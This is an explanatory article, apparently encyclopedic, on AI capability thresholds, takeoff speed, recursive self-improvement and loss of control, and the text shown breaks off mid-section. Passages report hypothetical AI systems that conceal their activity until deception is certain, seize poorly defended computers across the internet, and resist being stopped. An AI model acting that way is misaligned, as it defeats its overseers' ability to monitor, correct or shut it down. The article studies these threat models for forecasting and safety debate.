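# Capability thresholds, discontinuous progress and loss of control in AI development

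## What thresholds, discontinuities, fast takeoff and loss of control mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems grow more capable every year, and people have argued for decades about where that leads. Some writers expect AI to cross a threshold, a level of ability past which it improves in a leap or at enormous speed and people lose control of it. Others expect improvement to stay gradual, or to become very fast without a sudden break. The debate takes its arguments and vocabulary from philosophy, economics, games, the history of technology and, in recent years, measurements of AI systems, and writers often use one word for several events.

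### Good's intelligence explosion

The classic statement comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

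Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good's argument implicitly requires the process to repeat. The first machine builds a second, the second builds a third, and each must be better than the last at building AI. Even then, an explosion doesn't necessarily follow, because Good assumed nothing about how large each improvement is or how long it takes. If the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third is 5% better than the second, and each later gain is half the one before, every machine beats its predecessor but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. Good's argument therefore shows that a self-improvement loop could exist, but not that it would "unquestionably" lead to an explosion.

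Good treated control as a separate matter. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *What "RSI" means*). His article opens with the claim that human survival "depends on the early construction" of such a machine, so he was not warning against building one.

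### Four claims that can come apart

Good's passage and much of the writing since combine four separate claims: that the consequences of AI change in kind at some level of ability, that some measure of ability jumps, that progress becomes very fast, and that people lose control. Any of these can be true while the others are false. To see this with numbers, imagine an ability score that is 100 today and has been doubling every year, so that on the present trend it will reach 200 in a year and 800 in three.

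(a) One new release lifts the score overnight from 100 to 25,600. That is eight doublings, or eight years of progress at the old rate of one doubling a year. Afterwards the score returns to that rate. This is a discontinuity, a single step worth many years of earlier progress. It may have few consequences at first. If little in the world depends on the score until it reaches 100,000, people still have nearly two years before then.

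(b) The doublings come closer together, though no single release stands out. The first takes twelve months, the next eleven, then ten, and so on until the twelfth takes one month. The twelve doublings take six and a half years instead of twelve, and at one doubling a month the score multiplies by 4,096 in a year. The acceleration is hard to spot early on. After three years the accelerating score is about 1,000, compared with 800 on the old trend. After six years it is 51,200, compared with 6,400.

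(c) The score keeps doubling once a year. After three years and four months it passes 1,000, the level at which a system can do a certain job from start to finish without a person checking the steps. Employers who had used the system to assist workers can now use it to replace them. No one could tell from the graph where the effects change in kind.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. It ranges from one program escaping supervision for an hour to people permanently losing power over AI generally. The three curves do not determine whether it happens. The company behind the overnight jump might keep its new system on a closed network and be able to switch it off at will. Another company, whose score had not moved for a year, might give its systems permissions that nobody can revoke in time.

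Researchers do see links between the claims. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, from AI Impacts, a research project that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, suggests that a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough for one party to dominate the world, arguably requires a large discontinuity. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the range of human abilities.) But Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?* on the AI Impacts blog, thought that a world takeover could happen "without a step change in anything", though she considered it less likely. So a jump may raise the chance of losing control, but evidence against jumps is only partly reassuring.

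The phrase "capability threshold" has two uses. It can mean a level of ability at which consequences change in kind, such as the 1,000 in the last curve, whether or not anybody has noticed. In a company's safety policy, it means a level the company has chosen, at which the policy requires new safeguards. A sensible company sets its threshold below the level where the consequences change, to leave time to prepare, but it may misjudge that level and set the threshold too high.

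### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures the size of a jump in years, because the units of a score seldom mean much to an outsider. The researcher calculates how many years the jump would have taken on the trend up to the previous data point, then subtracts the years that actually passed. In the project's example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, that 200-unit increase would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts records discontinuities of at least ten years and calls those of at least 100 years large.

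The size of a discontinuity depends on whether earlier progress is judged to be linear or exponential, which AI Impacts' researchers decide by eye. If progress in the illustration had been exponential, running at two units a year when the measure stood at 600, the same step would be worth about 86 years, and the discontinuity would shrink to 81 years. A measure that stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress at once has no discontinuity, because the step is worth as many years of progress as have elapsed. AI Impacts excludes measures that start from zero, because the first scooter, for example, would count as infinitely many years of progress in the number of scooters.

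By this measure, the overnight jump from 100 to 25,600 is an eight-year discontinuity, or seven if the previous release was already a year old. Both figures fall short of the ten-year cut-off, even though the score has multiplied by 256. That cut-off suits bridges and ships but may be coarse for a field that moves this fast. The accelerating curve shows almost no discontinuity. Even against the original trend, its final doubling achieves a year of progress in a month, which puts it only eleven months ahead. AI Impacts accordingly says that a feedback loop in AI research "would not strictly be a discontinuity", though it adds that a fast enough loop would look much like one to the people living through it.

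### Fast and slow takeoff

"Takeoff" is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI that is far more capable. Definitions of a "slow" takeoff vary, and AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) compares two. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classed a takeoff lasting decades or centuries as slow, one lasting months or years as moderate, and one lasting minutes to days as fast. The AI researcher Paul Christiano instead proposed an economic test, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

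Christiano's test classes a takeoff as slow if a four-year doubling of world output finishes before a one-year doubling begins, so a slow takeoff could take only five years from the start of the first doubling to the end of the second. Under Bostrom's classification by calendar time, a five-year transition is moderate. World output has lately grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in a little over two decades. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling means 100%.

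By "slow" takeoff, Christiano means a smooth one. Raemon, in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, argues that a smooth takeoff may well arrive sooner than a sharp one, because AI of middling ability is already helping to build better AI, whereas in a sharp takeoff that help comes only near the end. He would prefer the terms "smooth" and "sharp". "Discontinuous" can also be confusing. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* appears to use it for a huge leap in performance that also lets a system gain a strategic advantage and dominate, which combines a claim about how performance improves with a claim about power.

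Fast takeoff can be defined as a transition from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI in months or less. It may or may not involve a discontinuity.

### The feedback loop

Good's loop is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do part or all of the research that produces better AI systems. Ord applies the term to everything from human researchers with a little help from AI to AI working alone, and to loops that fizzle out as well as loops that run away. By his definition, recursive self-improvement is already happening. Scribner reserves the term for a model that builds better versions of itself without human guidance, and reported in September 2026 that this had not yet happened. Both writers describe AI as increasingly involved in making its successors, so most of their apparent disagreement is about what the term means.

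One much-studied version is the software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of computer chips stays fixed and AI-made improvements to software drive accelerating progress. Whether progress accelerates depends on the returns parameter, which is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With the chips fixed, doubling efficiency allows twice as many AI researchers to run. If the parameter is 1, the doubled workforce just offsets the doubled effort needed for the next improvement, so each doubling takes as long as the one before. Above 1 the doublings speed up, and below 1 they slow down. Ord cautions that efficiency means more work from the same chips, so such models describe an explosion of labour, which is different from a machine becoming more intelligent.

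Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time between one AI system and the better one it helps to build. It limits how sharply growth can accelerate. Suppose a score took twelve months to double, then six, then three, with the interval halving each time without end. The intervals would add up to twenty-four months, so the score would pass every finite level within two years. This is a finite-time singularity. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects one to happen literally, since some real-world limit would stop the growth first. He also shows that it requires the generation time to shrink towards zero, which seems hard to achieve when each generation involves training models and waiting for experiments to finish.

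### Scores for AI, and intelligence as a game

To test any of this, researchers need a real score in place of the imaginary one. They get it from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Once the leading models get nearly everything right, a benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. Benchmarks can also show emergent abilities, which are near zero in smaller models and appear abruptly in larger ones on a given measure. Researchers then need further work to find out whether the abruptness comes from the model or from the scoring.

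A capabilities index combines many benchmarks into a single score. The research organisation Epoch AI uses 41 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index, and the AI company Anthropic has its own version. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and benchmarks on the same numerical scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on how far its capability is above or below the benchmark's difficulty. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together, so the scale can compare an old system with a new one even when no single test would suit both. The index has no natural unit. Epoch AI calls an index value on its own "an abstract number" and translates it into expected scores on particular benchmarks.

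The time horizon uses a more familiar unit, human working time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes the main series of estimates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, timed on human experts, at which an AI system is expected to succeed half the time. The system itself usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person. Its success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly software work, and the horizon depends heavily on the kind of work tested. One of the measure's designers, writing for METR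 (2026), reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that rely on vision.

Many arguments about thresholds treat intelligence as skill at a game, with one number for each player, fixed rules and a clear winner. A single number is a poor fit for systems whose time horizon varies 40-fold or more from one kind of work to another, and the people who run an AI system are not bound by fixed rules, since they can take away its computers partway through. The usual example is chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results against each other. Chess also has odds games, in which the stronger player starts without some pieces, so one can measure how much material a given lead in skill is worth. Treating AI and humanity as the two players makes it seem possible to calculate how much smarter a machine must be to defeat people. The capabilities index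 has some of the same structure, since it predicts a result from the difference between one number for the AI system and another for the benchmark.

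## Arguments for and against a sudden jump in capability

The arguments for expecting a sudden jump are older than these measures and were mostly verbal. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a dispute from late 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over whether an AI system could improve its own abilities very quickly, or "foom". Yudkowsky thought a single system could go from unimpressive to overwhelming in anything from hours to a few years. Hanson expected the change to spread through the whole economy, with many firms contributing, though not necessarily slowly. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) cites Hanson's prediction that a world economy with machine intelligence would double in between a month and a year. The two disagreed mainly about whether one project would leap ahead of everyone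 else.

In February 2018 Christiano and AI Impacts separately published arguments for a jump and replies to them. AI Impacts concluded that none of the arguments raised the chance of a large discontinuity in AI above the very low rate for technology in general, though it called the question open. Grace, who compiled the list, suspected that she was "probably missing things", because many people who had thought about the subject disagreed with her. Gloor (2019), in *Rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?*, asked where the rebuttals were and said he had found none convincing. Yudkowsky gave a long one in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript in which he responds to Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* section by section and then argues with Christiano.

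### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano's central argument would apply to almost any technology:

1. When many people are trying to build something valuable, someone usually builds a slightly worse version first.
2. A slightly worse version of extremely powerful AI would itself have enormous effects.
3. So the world will already be changing fast when extremely powerful AI arrives.

Christiano's argument against a sudden jump depends largely on investment. If a company can raise enough to train a system that could take over the world, he reasons, then six months earlier half the money would have bought a system that could transform the world, and somebody would have wanted the profits. In 2021 he put spending on AI research at around $10 billion a year and expected it to reach trillions, by which time few cheap improvements would be left to find. Spending has moved in that direction,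 and El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, gives a projected figure of $250 billion for 2025. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's account of the dispute.

Yudkowsky accepts that major technologies have precursors but denies that the precursors have nearly as much effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, it was close to that point but useless as a source of power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. No currency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas launched a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions. Progress can therefore look smooth on a well-chosen graph and still be abrupt in its effects. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a hypothetical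 AI system whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark, but in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely.

Bitcoin is one of the weaker examples. Its lead over its predecessors shows which product won a market, and one product can win by a wide margin even when the underlying technology improves gradually. Yudkowsky partly concedes this when he allows that whole industries do sometimes make money on the way to their greatest achievement. The reactor is a better example because physics sets its threshold.

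He also points to thresholds in an AI system's surroundings. A system that can conceal 95% of what it is doing has good reason to do nothing suspicious, but it may act once it is certain of concealing everything, so a small improvement in its ability to hide can completely change its behaviour. Regulation could also make AI's economic impact appear suddenly. If governments take years to let driverless cars onto the roads, moderately powerful AI may hardly show up in economic output before very powerful AI arrives.

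AI Impacts has a general reply to arguments from thresholds. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets travelled faster than 500 metres per second, manufacturers would spend up to a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might then jump, but value for money wouldn't, because the better gun would cost so much more. This reasoning works where buyers can see the threshold and are free to pay for what crossing it provides. It applies much less to concealment, because no one is offering to pay for a system that can deceive its owners.

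Part of the disagreement has now been tested. In 2021 Christiano predicted a series of poor coding assistants, each slightly better than the last, that would speed up programming considerably before anything drastic happened. Yudkowsky replied that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had "suddenly popped into existence" at a surprisingly high level. Christiano's prediction was closer to what happened next. Weaker systems came first, and companies used them. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. The claim that weaker systems would transform the wider economy is still untested, because world output has kept growing at around its usual rate, and Yudkowsky expected growth to stay on trend until the end.

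### Humans and chimpanzees

The argument that both sides take most seriously comes from evolution:

1. Human and chimpanzee ancestors separated only a few million years ago, and their brains still have similar anatomy.
2. Humans build nuclear reactors and spacecraft, and chimpanzees do nothing that is even a tenth of the way there.
3. So a modest change in the design of a mind can produce an enormous change in what it can do, and AI developers may stumble on such a change.

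In 2008 Yudkowsky compared the jump from chimpanzee to human intelligence to a machine that becomes far more powerful once someone adds the last gear. He said the evidence only "lightly suggests" such a threshold, because many adaptations can accumulate over several million years, and the human advantage could be the sum of them. According to Astral Codex Ten, the steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each involved about a fourfold increase in neurons, but only the second led to writing and mathematics. The seven million years since humans and chimpanzees diverged are 1.4% of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same share of AI's history since 1955 is about a year, which would leave very little time between chimpanzee-level and human-level systems. The blog calls this comparison forced.

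Christiano replies that natural selection favoured chimpanzees that survived and bred as chimpanzees, not those that were good at science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better engineers could go unused for millions of years. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company with excellent products that forgot to set up a sales department, and whose sales leap from almost nothing to millions once it does. Companies trying to make AI useful will not leave such an obvious gain untouched for long. A second objection, from AI Impacts, is that human success may owe less to individual cleverness than to language and the sharing of innovations across a population. Language models learn from that shared stock of knowledge from the beginning, so they may have no comparable step left to take.

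Yudkowsky grants that deliberate optimisation should change the shape of the curve somewhat, but he thinks Christiano explains away the one relevant case, human evolution, without saying what the new curve looks like. Evolution selected human brains for chipping flint and outwitting other humans, yet the same brains could also build nuclear plants. Yudkowsky infers that there must be designs in which a small change opens up many fields at once, whatever the designer was aiming at. Ngo criticises Christiano's reply at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, but moves only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. Astral Codex Ten also gives the comparison between humans and chimpanzees little weight.

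In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky infers from the fossil record that the returns on larger brains and better thinking did not fall off sharply on the way to humans. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same thinking on 19%. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, selection would have favored using less energy, and brains would have shrunk. Instead they grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. This is evidence against a barrier just below human ability, but it doesn't establish a sudden jump, because smooth progress would also produce steady returns.

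According to AI Impacts, the chimpanzee argument would be stronger if researchers showed that individual humans greatly outperform apes on particular cognitive measures, that this difference explains human success better than shared culture does, and that brain size has a large measurable effect on important skills. AI allows a more direct test, since developers can train increasingly large models and see whether many abilities appear together.

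### One missing insight

Another argument for a sudden jump is that intelligence may be simple. If a general mind depends on only a handful of ideas, researchers might already have all but one. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* suggests that if one key insight eludes programmers for long enough, everything else will improve in the meantime, and finding it could take the system from below human level to far above it. Yudkowsky's examples include AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure program from the AI company DeepMind. He thinks precursors for its many parts existed around the field, but only DeepMind knew how to combine them.

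Hanson's best counterexample is Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and in 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. He had the key insights of personal computing years before almost anyone else. Yet his team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had visited the future and seen modern software.

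AI Impacts makes a similar point about inventions in general. People have invented many simple things, and large discontinuities are rare, so simplicity alone is not much of a reason to expect one. Christiano adds that successful AI applications have so far depended little on single insights. Yudkowsky answered with the example of the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models. The transformer mattered enormously, but it also shows that a sudden insight can have gradual effects, since the models that used it took years to reach their present abilities as developers made them larger and trained them on more data.

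The testable premise is that single ideas in AI have produced large jumps on measures people were already trying to improve. AI Impacts says one clear recent case would make it consider further jumps more likely. The usual candidate is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games. AI Impacts had not investigated it, and Christiano thought Yudkowsky greatly overstated how far it departed from the trend.

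### Computing power waiting for better software

A new idea would take effect faster if the hardware to exploit it were already in place. In a "hardware overhang", the world has far more computing power than existing AI software can use well, so an improved program can spread across it at once. Yudkowsky noted in 2008 that hominid brains had grown fivefold in about five million years, whereas an AI system might move onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

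Yudkowsky's main example is an AI system that runs on a thousand processors and is improving itself so slowly that its current plans will take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or finds a legal way to rent a great many. He supposes that ten thousand times as much computing power makes it only ten times faster at improving itself. The fifty-year plan now takes five years, and each improvement it finds applies to ten thousand times as much hardware. On these numbers, the overhang alone does not produce a takeoff in minutes, but it could push a system that was barely improving past the point where each improvement leads to more improvements.

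AI Impacts replies that if extra hardware were a cheap way to improve results, developers would already be using it. They would reach any given level of ability on very large machines, with little spare capacity for a sudden expansion. Copying a new system onto many computers also wouldn't create a jump if those computers were already running a slightly worse one. On this view, an overhang can amplify a jump with another cause but can't start one.

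Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that a system "already using huge amounts of available hardware" could not take off merely by adding a hundred times as much. The leading AI companies now train and run their models on some of the largest computer installations in existence, so the argument from a hardware overhang is weaker than it was when researchers worked on a few machines. A jump could still come from a software overhang, in which a discovery makes the same chips do much more useful work. Researchers could gather evidence on this by measuring how much less computing power a given level of performance needs from one year to the next, and whether the savings come in small steps or large ones.

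### A multiplier just above one

In December 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built a pile of uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. If k is 0.999, a chain that begins with one neutron produces about 1,000 in all before dying out. If k is 1.001, the number of neutrons in each generation keeps rising on average, reaching about 22,000 after 10,000 generations.

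Yudkowsky compared a self-improving AI system to a uranium pile in 2008. When he described Fermi's pile in detail in 2013, he said that he intended no argument by analogy. In 2021, however, he used the comparison to object to Christiano's claim that AI which is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that continuous feedback loops are not so gentle, citing the "very huge gap" between the behaviour of a pile with a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 and one with a factor of 1.001. In the AI version of the argument, each improvement helps a system find others. If an improvement leads on average to slightly less than one more of the same size, progress dies out. If it leads to slightly more than one, progress accelerates. A small gain in ability could therefore move a system from the first case to the second.

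The difference is real, but it takes many generations to appear. At a multiplier, k, of 1.001, the number of neutrons takes almost 700 generations to double. Whether onlookers experience a jump therefore depends on how long a generation lasts. Fermi's pile had a multiplier of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes, growing about 16,000-fold before he shut it down after twenty-eight minutes. Output grew that slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the breakdown of the fragments that splitting leaves behind. With the same multiplier and no reliance on the late neutrons, output would have doubled every tenth of a second and grown 16,000-fold in less than a second and a half.

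For AI, the counterpart to the generation time in a chain reaction is the time each improvement takes. Even with a multiplier well above 1, people have time to respond if every improvement requires months of training, but not if a system can improve its own code within an hour. Yudkowsky expects an AI system to prefer the faster route. He compares an investment that returns 100 times its value in a year with one that returns 1.001 times its value in an hour, which grows more than 6,000-fold in a year if continually reinvested. He also notes that the comparison with uranium is limited because uranium bricks do not try to push the control rod back out.

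Christiano replies that AI research, unlike the pile, is already progressing before AI contributes to it. Suppose human researchers contribute ten units of progress a year, while AI contributes one unit in the first year, three in the next, then ten, then thirty. Total progress goes from 11 units to 13, 20 and 40. Progress accelerates markedly, but AI overtakes people when it is about as productive as they are. Christiano asks why AI would overtake people only once it can double its abilities in ten seconds, rather than when it can double them in a year. He allows that if people refuse to use AI for AI research and then change their minds, all the withheld progress could arrive at once.

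Yudkowsky objected that he did not know how anyone would measure the rate of AI progress, or what would go on the vertical axis of a graph. That objection is now somewhat weaker. Salvaggio reports a November 2026 estimate by METR that Anthropic's benchmark scores had lately improved twice as fast as in earlier years, and that help from AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. If the estimate is right, AI's help added about 80% of the earlier rate of improvement. That is close to the crossover Christiano described, though the estimate covers only one company and benchmarks with checkable answers.

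### Self-improvement and what might slow it

The chain reaction analogy doesn't settle whether the multiplier for AI is above 1. Yudkowsky thinks it is, partly because an AI system could use its gains to improve its own ability to think. People have invented writing, science and computers, but they could never use these inventions to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. He compares this to the difference between spending the interest on a bond and reinvesting it. Once an AI system's gains go back into the system, he expects improvement either to fizzle or to explode. A smooth, manageable rise would require returns to diminish at just the right rate, which he called flying through a "keyhole".

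Many self-improvement loops would accelerate over years, between the extremes of fizzling out and exploding overnight, and people would have time to see them coming. The claim that a loop must do one or the other therefore needs a further premise about speed, which again depends on generation times.

AI Impacts objects that feedback loops are common but very rarely grow fast enough, or for long enough, to dominate anything. Hanson similarly argued that anyone can invent an abstraction to describe the far future, so people should trust only those that have already proved useful on familiar cases. Yudkowsky asked how someone using that rule could have foreseen human intelligence before it existed. Hanson admitted that some observers might not have had enough evidence to foresee this exception, but he was defending a rule that works most of the time.

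In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the growth assumption behind the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. The hypothesis requires intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, and Thorstad gives several reasons to doubt this. Good ideas become harder to find as a field matures. Economists have estimated, for example, that doubling the density of computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Any step that is hard to improve can also hold back the rest, and hardware has physical limits. In many fields, exponential increases in computing power have produced only roughly linear gains in performance. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary hypothesis needs strong evidence, and he finds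 that Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers do not provide it.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* describes a possible world with severely diminishing returns, in which the gain from any amount of thinking equals its logarithm. With logarithms to base ten, a million units of thinking yield a gain of 6. Adding that 6 to the million raises the next gain only to about 6.000003, so the self-improvement loop adds almost nothing. Yudkowsky responds with the fossil record, in which hominid intelligence does not seem to have needed ten times as much evolution for each further step. The point about chip researchers is harder to dismiss, but it isn't decisive, because a growing workforce can offset growing difficulty, and a self-improvement loop supplies a growing workforce. Whether that workforce grows fast enough depends on the returns parameter, which researchers can estimate from records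 of software progress and research effort.

Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that experiments are the bottleneck. He simulates an agent that chooses hypotheses and tests them one at a time, and treats intelligence as the chance that it picks the best available hypothesis instead of choosing at random. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, a perfect chooser succeeds on every test, while an agent that picks deliberately only 10% of the time succeeds on 19%, so the perfect chooser is about five times faster. This advantage grows as productive hypotheses become rarer, but never exceeds tenfold. When each test takes a hundred times longer, as Luuk assumes for physical experiments, even the perfect chooser needs 902 units of time to finish instead of 9.4.

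The tenfold cap follows from the simulation's assumptions. Luuk fixes the length of a test regardless of the agent's intelligence, so a more intelligent agent cannot design a quicker one. He also does not let the agent run many tests at once. The simulation does show that a very intelligent system could still be slow at work that involves waiting for the physical world. Luuk accepts that this protection is weaker in purely digital fields, and much AI research is digital, though training runs also take time.

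Other recent sceptics argue that people still supply the essential steps. El Louadi wrote in November 2025 that human teams had conceived every major advance in AI design since 2023, and that no system had shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement. He also found no bend in the smooth curves that relate computing power to model performance. As further evidence of diminishing returns, he notes that annual gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose. The MMLU slowdown is poor evidence, because scores on any exam stop rising as they approach full marks. Yudkowsky would also predict no explosion from systems below his threshold. El Louadi's stronger point is that humans conceived the advances, though this describes the situation only as of 2025.

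Salvaggio describes a more recent test, a 2026 experiment in which researchers gave AI agents questions from unpublished papers submitted to the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The agents did not see the papers, and the people who had written the papers graded the results. The agents coped with the engineering but did badly at choosing hypotheses, using feedback and abandoning approaches that had failed. Salvaggio thinks this is because developers train models mainly on tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics. Progress on those tasks need not carry over to the judgement that research requires.

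If people still do a fifth of the work at their old speed, research can go at most five times faster, even if AI does everything else instantly. If they do a twentieth, the limit is twenty times. Full automation would remove this limit, which makes it look like a threshold. Christiano expects no jump there, because companies would already have rearranged the work so that people were adding only a little to its output by the time they left the process. Yudkowsky replied that this poorly describes how people gave way to machines in Go. Companies could settle the question by recording which research steps are delayed waiting for a person, and for how long.

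In posts from 2008, Yudkowsky also named outcomes that would count against his view. He did not expect a self-improving AI system to climb from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stop, or programmers to be able to push a system smoothly past that level without setting off an intelligence explosion. He thought it possible, though less likely, that programmers would push a system smoothly as far as average human ability, and said this "would count as a hit against me to some degree". AI development up to late 2026 has looked more like that path than like a lone program rewriting itself, since thousands of researchers have driven it, using very large amounts of hardware and growing help from their models. Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect AI to do a growing share of the research, so that growth alone does not favor either view. They disagree about how fast progress will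 be when AI does nearly all of it.

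## Equations for AI that improves AI

How fast AI would improve at that point depends on whether each gain makes the next one come sooner or later. Economists and computer scientists have tried to work this out with growth equations like those they use for populations and economies. Ord starts from the one behind many recent models:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is a measure of how good AI is, t is time, and dA/dt is the rate at which A rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r sets how strongly the current level of A affects its own growth. Suppose A starts at 1, k is 1 and t is in years.

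- If r = 0, A rises by 1 every year whatever its level, and reaches 11 after ten years. This is linear growth.
- If r = 1, A rises in proportion to itself. It multiplies by about 2.7 every year and reaches about 22,000 after ten. This is exponential growth.
- If r = 2, doubling A quadruples the rate at which it rises. A reaches 2 after six months, 10 after about eleven months and 100 with less than four days of the year to go. It passes every finite level before the year ends, which makes this a finite-time singularity.

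Every exponent above 1 produces a singularity, though not necessarily soon. With r = 1.001 and the same starting point, it arrives after a thousand years.

### Where the exponent comes from

The usual way to derive r for AI comes from the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 proposed what economists call a semi-endogenous growth model. Technology improves because people do research, but ideas keep getting harder to find, so steady growth requires more and more researchers. In Ord's notation, the model is

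dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

- A is now the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given stock of chips.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ, which is at most 1, measures how well research divides among people working at the same time. They duplicate each other's work and need coordinating, so if λ is 0.6, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by only about 52%.
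- β, which is above 0, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers achieve about 29% less percentage growth each time efficiency doubles.

If the number of human researchers stays fixed, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises. Now suppose AI does the research. The amount of AI labour is the stock of computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which software uses it, so L = CA. Putting CA in place of L gives

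dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With the chips fixed, δC^λ is constant, and the equation has the same form as the one above, with r = 1 + λ − β. The exponent r exceeds 1 when λ exceeds β. Progress then accelerates, because the extra AI researchers speed it up by more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down.

The letter r is used for two different quantities, which can mislead readers. Ord uses it for the exponent, 1 + λ − β. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses it for the returns parameter, which is λ/β in these symbols. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.2, the exponent is 1.4 and the returns parameter is 3. Both pass 1 when λ equals β, so either can be used to tell whether growth accelerates, but their values are not otherwise comparable.

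The table shows what the equation implies if λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| β | Returns parameter | Exponent | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 11% longer | 16.7 years | never |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | the same | 10 years | never |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 7% shorter | 7.5 years | after 14.9 years |
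| 0.2 | 3 | 1.4 | 24% shorter | 3.9 years | after 4.1 years |

A returns parameter above 1 means that progress accelerates, but it can still be slow. If the first doubling takes a year, a thousandfold gain, or about ten doublings, takes seven and a half years at a parameter of 1.2. Progress that is slowing down can also be very fast if it starts fast. If the first doubling takes a month, even a parameter of 0.8 gives ten doublings in about 17 months. Eth and Davidson expect a fast start, arguing that soon after AI can do all of AI research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. The returns parameter bears only on whether progress accelerates further after that.

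### Why the length of the loop matters

The equations above treat feedback as instantaneous, as if each small gain in efficiency immediately sped up the search for the next, but real feedback loops take time. Ord illustrates the difference with an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of improving them. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, and speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year.

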